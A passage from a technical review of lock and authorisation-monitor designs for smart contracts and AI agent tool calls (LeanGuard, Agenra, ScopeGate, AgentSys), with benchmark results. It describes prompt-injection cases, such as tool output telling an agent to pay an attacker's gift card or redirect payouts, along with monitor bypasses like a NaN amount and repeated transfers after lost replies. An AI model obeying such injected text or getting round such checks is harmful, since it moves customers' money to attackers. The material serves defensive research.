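Cecchetti and colleagues left open how to build the locks, but suggested using the runtime, a monitor or a library. *Decoupling Reentrancy Protection from Smart Contract Implementation Logic* (Joshi and Golab, 2026) puts them in a proxy, a contract that stands in front of another and receives all its calls. The proxy, called Sentinel, checks a lock, sets it, runs the real contract's code and then releases the lock. The real contract's developers don't have to add any locks.

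In its simpler mode, Sentinel keeps the lock in its own storage and protects one contract. In its other mode, a separate registry contract holds one lock for each "domain", a group of contracts that depend on each other. A call to any contract in a domain locks the whole domain. Sentinel also refuses read-only calls while the lock is on, to prevent read-only reentrancy. It recognises a read-only call by trying to write an empty log message, which the EVM forbids in such calls.

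Joshi and Golab tested Sentinel on 70 vulnerable contracts, some real and some made by a tool that plants bugs. They compared it with OpenZeppelin's lock and with LiqGuard, which checks a contract's balance against the balance expected from its records.

| Attack re-enters through | Sentinel | OpenZeppelin | LiqGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same function | 38 of 38 | 38 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Another function of the contract | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
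| Another contract | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Total stopped | 70 of 70 | 51 of 70 | 45 of 70 |

Only Sentinel stopped any of the attacks through another contract. The paper rounds its success rate up to 40% higher; 70 is 37% more than 51. The attacks were actually executed, mostly on a local test blockchain and some on a public test network. Slither, the best of three detection tools run on the same contracts, recognised about 71% of them as vulnerable.

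All 70 contracts are vulnerable, though, so the scores measure only how many attacks Sentinel stops. A proxy that refused every call would also score 70. The second direction of Ren and colleagues' theorem rules out such overblocking for their own checks, but Sentinel has no equivalent result. The published pseudocode gives some reason for concern, because while a domain's lock is on, the proxy refuses every call that could change anything, whoever the caller is. If OrderBook and the vault had shared a domain, the attacker's call to the vault would have failed, but so would any call that OrderBook itself needed to make to the vault during an order. By contrast, the lock in *Type-Confusion Security* lets trusted functions call each other.

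The shared lock adds about 53,000 gas to a transaction, and the simpler mode adds about 25,000. Joshi and Golab put a typical financial transaction at 200,000 to 500,000 gas, so the shared lock increases gas use by about 11% to 27%. Sentinel also runs the real contract's code through `DELEGATECALL`, so eThor's soundness proof does not cover the combined program.

### A rule against recursive agents

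The other lock outside a program's own code so far exists only as a sentence in a design. *AGNT2* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a blockchain layer on which AI agents hire and pay each other. Its central operation, COMPOSE, groups several calls to agents and specifies which calls depend on others. If any call fails, the system cancels the whole group, and it holds all payments until the outcome is clear.

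Within a COMPOSE, the system would not invoke an agent recursively unless the group's plan explicitly permits it and defines when the recursion ends. Pan's proposal, in which tools declare whether they allow re-entry, also forbids it by default. The exception allows useful loops, such as two agents passing a draft back and forth until it is good enough, but the system would cap the number of rounds.

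As worded, the rule covers only recursion inside one COMPOSE, not an agent that receives a second, separate request before finishing the first. It also applies only to agents and, like Pan's declarations, doesn't cover the records they share.

Ruan and Zhang describe the rule in two sentences of an appendix and give no algorithm for it. The layer that would enforce it doesn't exist yet, even as a prototype. They did build a contract that holds and releases the payments, and it passes all 16 of its tests. Those tests cover cases such as invalid signatures and expired deadlines, but the paper reports none in which an agent calls itself. Even a working COMPOSE could return the payments it holds but not undo what the agents had already done outside the system.

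## Authorisation checks at the moment of the call

The lock in *Type-Confusion Security* blocks calls that arrive at the wrong moment, but it cannot check whether a manager approved an $80 refund. That requires comparing each call's order number and amount with the approvals on record. Several teams do this with a small program that every tool call must pass before it runs. Security engineers call such a program a reference monitor, and the gate in NOMOS occupies the same position. The model stays unverified and may request anything. Any proof covers only the monitor, which is ordinary code and far smaller than a model.

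### What common frameworks check by default

A popular framework may not include such a check by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited the public source code of three products, each at a fixed version, by tracing a tool call from the model's output to the tool. None of the three had a default check that would block unauthorised values.

| Framework | Default check | What the model can still choose |
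|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The tool exists, and usually its arguments have the right form | Any well-formed values |
| LlamaIndex | The tool exists | The values it passes to the tool |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | The developer has enabled the action, and the account key permits it | Amount, customer and other payment details |

A payout tool that takes an account number will accept an attacker's account number. LangChain and LlamaIndex support a human approval step, but developers have to set it up themselves. LangChain's callbacks can observe a call, but their return value doesn't stop it.

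To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker. LangChain ran the call on a mock payment system, and a similar test worked on LlamaIndex. These tests show what a framework does with a bad call. To show how often models make one, Mellafe Zuvic cites a companion benchmark of 27 models, in which malicious text presented the harmful action as part of the user's task. Cheaper models attempted the action 60% of the time on average, and flagship models 19%.

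The audit doesn't show that products built on these frameworks are open to attack, because the products' developers may have added checks. Mellafe Zuvic tested no live service and did not examine Stripe's remote MCP server.

### Checks that keep no record

Mellafe Zuvic's own monitor, ScopeGate, allows a call only if the operator has listed the tool, the restricted arguments have permitted values, and any payment is below a ceiling. Some tools also need an idempotency key, a label that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request. ScopeGate refused all 48 hand-written attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that could read the reasons for each refusal. It also allowed ten legitimate calls, too few to estimate how often it would block real work.

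Authorisation checks are easy to get wrong. An earlier version of ScopeGate refused a payment if the amount was greater than the ceiling. The special value "not a number" (NaN) is not greater than anything, so a payment with that amount passed the check. The repaired version requires a finite number within the permitted range.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a similar check, which became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools blocks every call unless a policy permits it. Customers write the policies in a language called Cedar. One example policy permits refunds below $500. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that Cedar has no loops or stateful operations, so software can analyse policies mathematically.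 The software can find a policy that no request could satisfy, or show that an edited policy permits more than the old version did.

The same simplicity limits what a policy can enforce. Cedar returns the same decision for identical requests, so a policy that allows an $80 refund once will allow it again. ScopeGate's published procedure checks that a refund has an idempotency key but doesn't look up earlier refunds. To make an approval valid only once, the shop would need another program to record when the approval is used and pass that information to the check.

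### One call through LeanGuard

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, built a monitor that keeps its own record. They wrote it in the proof checker Lean, which is also a programming language. In their example, a customer wants to exchange an item. A malicious note in a tool's output tells the agent to put the price difference on an attacker's gift card and claims that the customer has agreed. The agent requests the exchange with that card, and LeanGuard handles the call in five steps:

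1. The host program intercepts the call before it reaches the tool.
2. An adapter takes a snapshot of the shop's real records and extracts the relevant facts, such as who owns the order. The snapshot carries a revision identifier computed from the data on which the decision depends, so a change in the data changes the identifier.
3. LeanGuard checks the call against the policy, using the snapshot and its journal of earlier events.
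4. If the policy allows the call, LeanGuard writes a reservation in the journal, and only then does the tool run.
5. When the tool finishes, LeanGuard records success, failure or an unknown outcome.

This call fails at the third step because the card isn't on the customer's account and the journal contains no confirmation from the customer. The note's claim has no effect, since text in a tool's output never counts as evidence. LeanGuard returns the failed rules and a hint. The agent asks the customer, who confirms the exchange on a trusted screen, and the corrected call passes.

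The policy has three kinds of rule: permits, requirements and prohibitions. If $p$, $r$ and $f$ stand for the rules of each kind that apply to a call $c$, then

$$allow(c) \iff \bigvee_p p(c) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_r r(c) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_f \neg f(c) \;\wedge\; \textit{no errors}$$

LeanGuard allows a call only if at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, and no prohibition applies. It treats missing or malformed data as an error and so refuses the call. Rules can also refer to the past, for example by requiring that the agent has already read this order or that a condition has held continuously since some earlier event.

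Sankar and colleagues defined the meaning of these rules separately, in a standard temporal logic, and proved that the running code agrees with that definition on every possible history. Securify's patterns lacked such a link. The proof starts from the formal rules, so people still had to check that those rules matched the shop's prose policy. The guarantee also assumes that the adapter reports the records correctly and that every consequential call goes through the monitor.

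### Retries, overlaps and lost replies

Writing the reservation before the tool runs protects against a second request that arrives while the first is in progress. If the journal listed only completed refunds, the second request would pass the check because the first refund wouldn't be recorded yet. LeanGuard makes a single-use operation unavailable as soon as its reservation is in the journal. If the payment service never replies, the reservation stays, so the agent can't simply try again.

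The customer's confirmation is also valid only once, for one action with particular arguments, on one resource, at one revision of the records. A "yes" to an $80 refund can't authorise a $90 refund or a second $80 refund.

Single-use tokens alone would not stop an agent from repeating a confirmed action. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who confirms one transfer of $500. The system issues a token and the transfer succeeds, but the reply gets lost. The agent asks again, the system issues a new token, and a second $500 leaves the account. Each token was used only once, yet the user's single confirmation authorised both transfers. In 10,152 test runs with uncertain outcomes, agents frequently repeated the same action in this way.

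Their remedy, CapLease, keeps one permanent record for each pair of action and confirmation. If the user allowed $b$ uses, the record ensures that

$$N_{effect} \leq N_{admit} \leq N_{issue} \leq b$$

where the three counts are actions that took effect, actions the system admitted and uses it issued. After a lost reply, CapLease retries with the same idempotency key, whereas LeanGuard keeps the reservation and doesn't retry automatically. The limit on effects holds only if the outside service recognises the repeated key. When an agent delegates work, CapLease sets aside part of the parent's budget for the child, so the two can't both spend the same approval.

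A budget also can't control which call uses it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a race in which an injected message uses up the monitor's budget, and the monitor then refuses the agent's legitimate reply.

A reservation doesn't keep the facts behind it up to date either. If the manager withdraws an approval after LeanGuard's decision but before the payment, the result is a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested this case, and three weaker checks let the unauthorised change through. Only a check inside the protected system, made while that system held its own lock, stopped it. The monitor in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) records the expected versions of the history and state in each reservation, and allows the action only if both still match.

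### What LeanGuard blocked

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They used $\tau^2$-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer, an airline and a telecom company, and DTap, which tests resistance to malicious instructions. The "with LeanGuard" column shows results for the version that explains its refusals.

| Measure | No guard | With LeanGuard |
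|---|---|---|
| $\tau^2$-bench: all tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| $\tau^2$-bench: retail tasks completed | 73.9% | 66.0% |
| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap: indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| DTap: legitimate tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

On $\tau^2$-bench, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that broke the formal policy and changed the records. With LeanGuard they made none, as its design guarantees. The overall drop in completed tasks was small enough to be due to chance, but the drop in retail was larger. When one model ran the official test tasks four times, its retail score was 86.9% without LeanGuard and 75.0% with it. When LeanGuard refused calls without an explanation, the overall score fell to 68.9%, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

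The fall from 53.1% to 12.5% on DTap has a simpler cause, which is that the researchers let the agents read but not write, so no agent could make a booking, place a trade or send an e-mail. Success on legitimate tasks fell to zero in travel, finance and law. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely require writing, it stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The 12.5% is therefore weak evidence of how LeanGuard would perform with normal permissions, and the same restriction makes its protection look better than it would be with them.

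In all 289 DTap attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard admitted no call that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's written answer, such as a false bill or a manipulated diagnosis, which a check on tool calls can't stop.

These tests provide some evidence about repeated calls. Of 1,613 policy refusals on $\tau^2$-bench, 191 concerned an action the agent had already completed. The test of confirmations was weaker, because DTap supplied no confirmations and another language model simulated the confirmation screen on $\tau^2$-bench, sometimes incorrectly. Sankar and colleagues report no test in which one tool call runs inside another.

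### Agenra and permissions that run out

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, also put a checker written in Lean between the agent and its tools, but they concentrate on permissions with a limited number of uses. In their main example, an agent must send the public parts of a private report to Alice, at most once. The developer writes a policy with these rules:

- The original report is confidential, and only public data may go out by e-mail.
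- The body of the message must come from `Sanitize`, a function that keeps only the public fields.
- The address must come from a particular look-up in the company directory.
- The user's permissions and the application's permissions each allow one message.

When the agent calls `Send`, it names stored values instead of supplying their text. Agenra retrieves those values itself, so the agent can't claim to send the public version while passing the private one. Agenra then checks the data's classification, where the body came from, the recipient and how many uses remain. If every check passes, it deducts one use from both sets of permissions before the tool runs. A developer can also require a reviewer's approval for the exact call, which Agenra uses up at the same moment.

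Limited permissions can have surprising effects when developers change them. Agenra searches a list of permissions in order and uses the first that fits. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and a developer widens the first permission to cover either file:

| Permissions, in order | Delete A, then B | Delete A twice |
|---|---|---|
| B once; A once | Allowed | Blocked |
| A or B once; A once | Blocked | Allowed |

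After the change, deleting A uses up the wider permission and leaves nothing for B. The developer has only added a right, but a legitimate task now fails and a forbidden one succeeds. Choosing permissions more carefully can't always prevent this. If one permission covers A or B and another covers A or C, a request for A must use up one of them, and the next request may be for the file that only the used permission covered.

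Agenra therefore checks whether a change preserves every series of calls that the old policy allowed. Python code proposes a way to match each use of an old permission with a use of a new one, and Lean checks that the match still works after every further call. Passing this check doesn't show that the new policy is safe. If the developer allows two messages to Alice instead of one, every old task still works, but the agent can now send a second message with a second approval.

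### What Agenra's proofs assume

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues proved that each call that needs approval uses an approval for exactly that call, and that no approval is used twice, even if the tool fails. They also proved that no permission is used more times than it allows. All these results assume that calls do not overlap.

The implementation enforces this with a lock that blocks every other call, including a re-entrant one, until Agenra has processed the first call's result. The assumption would not hold in other harnesses. *Agentao* (2026) describes one that can run independent tools in parallel and makes calls wait only if they use the same tool instance. In the shop, two calls to the refund tool would run one at a time, but a refund and an exchange that shared an approval might run at the same time.

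Agenra never restores a permission after a failed call, much as NOMOS never restores a confirmation. If the mail server is down when the agent tries to write to Alice, the agent loses its one attempt.

The proofs also rely on the developer's description of each tool. In one test, the description of a tool that deleted several files listed fewer deletions than the tool performed, and Agenra allowed an unlisted one. The proofs don't cover the Python code that translates policies and runs the tools.

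### How Agenra performed

The researchers wrote 51 policy changes. Agenra approved all 21 that preserved the old tasks and none of the 30 that broke one. This is a good result, but nobody knows how closely those changes resemble the ones developers make. Agenra also approved a real change from Dyad, an open-source app builder, which raised the limit on free messages from five to ten. Agenra's model of Dyad isn't exact, because Dyad returns a message to the user's allowance after a failure and the model doesn't.

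The researchers tested live agents with Agenra, with a simple guard they wrote by hand for the task, and with no guard. In 20 attacked runs without a guard, a Qwen model sent the private report 15 times and a Hermes model once. Either guard reduced both figures to zero. Qwen delivered the correct report in only 5 of the 20 runs and Hermes in 10, with or without a guard, so Agenra did not cause the low success rates. In another trial, however, Agenra blocked a legitimate task that deleted A and B because of overlapping permissions.

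The simple guard did as well as Agenra against these attacks, and its rules were better in one respect. Agenra's policy in these trials did not yet require the message body to come from `Sanitize`. When the researchers replayed the recorded calls, Agenra accepted five with a body from the wrong source, while the simple guard rejected all five. Agenra rejected them after the researchers added the rule. In the GitHub tests, no attack succeeded against three configurations of Claude models even without a guard, so those tests show no benefit from either guard.

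### A language model as the checker

*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) relies on a language model for the authorisation decision and offers no proof. Its main defence is to limit what the agent reads. Before each tool call, the main agent lists the fields it wants back, such as a name and an e-mail address. A separate worker agent reads the tool's full output and returns only those fields, so malicious instructions elsewhere in the output don't stay in the main agent's conversation. A worker can call further tools, each with its own worker, so nested calls are a normal part of the design.

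In AgentSys, when a worker proposes a call to a tool that changes something, a model called the validator checks whether the call fits the user's request. The validator receives the request, the earlier calls and the proposed call, but not the tools' raw output. This keeps most malicious text out of its input, although an attacker's text could still appear in the proposed call's arguments. If the validator rejects the call, AgentSys strips the raw output of anything that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again a limited number of times.

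The main agent's own calls skip the validator. This would be reasonable if the agent's conversation contained nothing from an attacker, but Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a returned name can contain an instruction. The paper describes returned values as "schema-validated", yet the main agent checks only that they are in JSON format.

AgentSys did very well on AgentDojo's simulated tasks with GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model:

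| Version | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.7% | 63.5% |
| Full AgentSys | 0.8% | 64.4% |
| Separate workers only | 2.2% | 56.1% |
| Workers and cleaning of every output, no validator | 0.2% | 50.9% |

Most of the protection comes from the separate workers, and removing the validator while cleaning every output stops even more attacks. The validator mainly limits the cleaning, which can remove information that a task needs. When another model repeatedly refined the attacks, their success rate rose to 2.1% overall and 6.9% in banking. On ASB, a second benchmark, the success rate was 4.25% with the standard attack. These rates are low, but they depend on the attacks tested, and the validator can still approve a harmful call.

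### The double refund under each design

The designs treat the second agent's request in the shop's double refund differently:

| System | Ordering property | Nesting property | Does a proof cover nested calls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeGate | Yes, for calls that go through it | No | There is no proof |
| AWS's gateway | Yes, for calls that go through it | No | No, the analysis concerns policies |
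| LeanGuard | Yes, for calls that go through it | Only if the policy forbids overlapping calls | Yes, for each decision, but not for their combined effect |
| Agenra | Yes, for calls that go through it | Yes, because a lock prevents nested calls | No |
| AgentSys | No, top-level calls are exempt | No | There is no proof |

ScopeGate and the gateway would allow the inner refund unless another program had already marked the approval as used. AgentSys might stop it, because the validator could detect the earlier refund in the list of calls, but nothing requires the validator to refuse.

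LeanGuard would refuse the inner refund if the policy made each approval valid only once, because the outer refund's reservation is already in the journal. Its proof applies to every history, including one with an unfinished call, so it covers this decision. But a single-use rule protects only the approval, and an inner call could still change another record that the outer refund depends on. The DTap policy prevents this by refusing any call while an earlier one is unresolved. This is effectively a lock over the whole agent, so it also blocks harmless calls.

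The theorem doesn't guarantee the nesting property, because a developer could leave that rule out and the proof would still hold. It also doesn't prove that LeanGuard checks a call and records its reservation in a single step. This doesn't matter for a nested call, because the outer reservation is in the journal before the tool starts. But if two calls run in parallel, the host has to prevent both from passing the check before either reservation exists.

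Agenra's lock would stop the inner refund before any policy check, but the lock is part of the implementation, and the proofs only assume that it works. Like the lock in *Type-Confusion Security*, it would also block harmless calls from the second agent.

Both monitors can refuse the inner call only if it reaches them. If the refund tool started the second agent in a separate harness with its own access to the payment account, the request would bypass both. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) handles part of this problem in the operating system. Its kernel identifies the calling agent to each tool with a badge that the agent can't change, so a hijacked agent can't pass itself off as another. The shop would still have to put the payment account behind such a tool and remove every other route to it.
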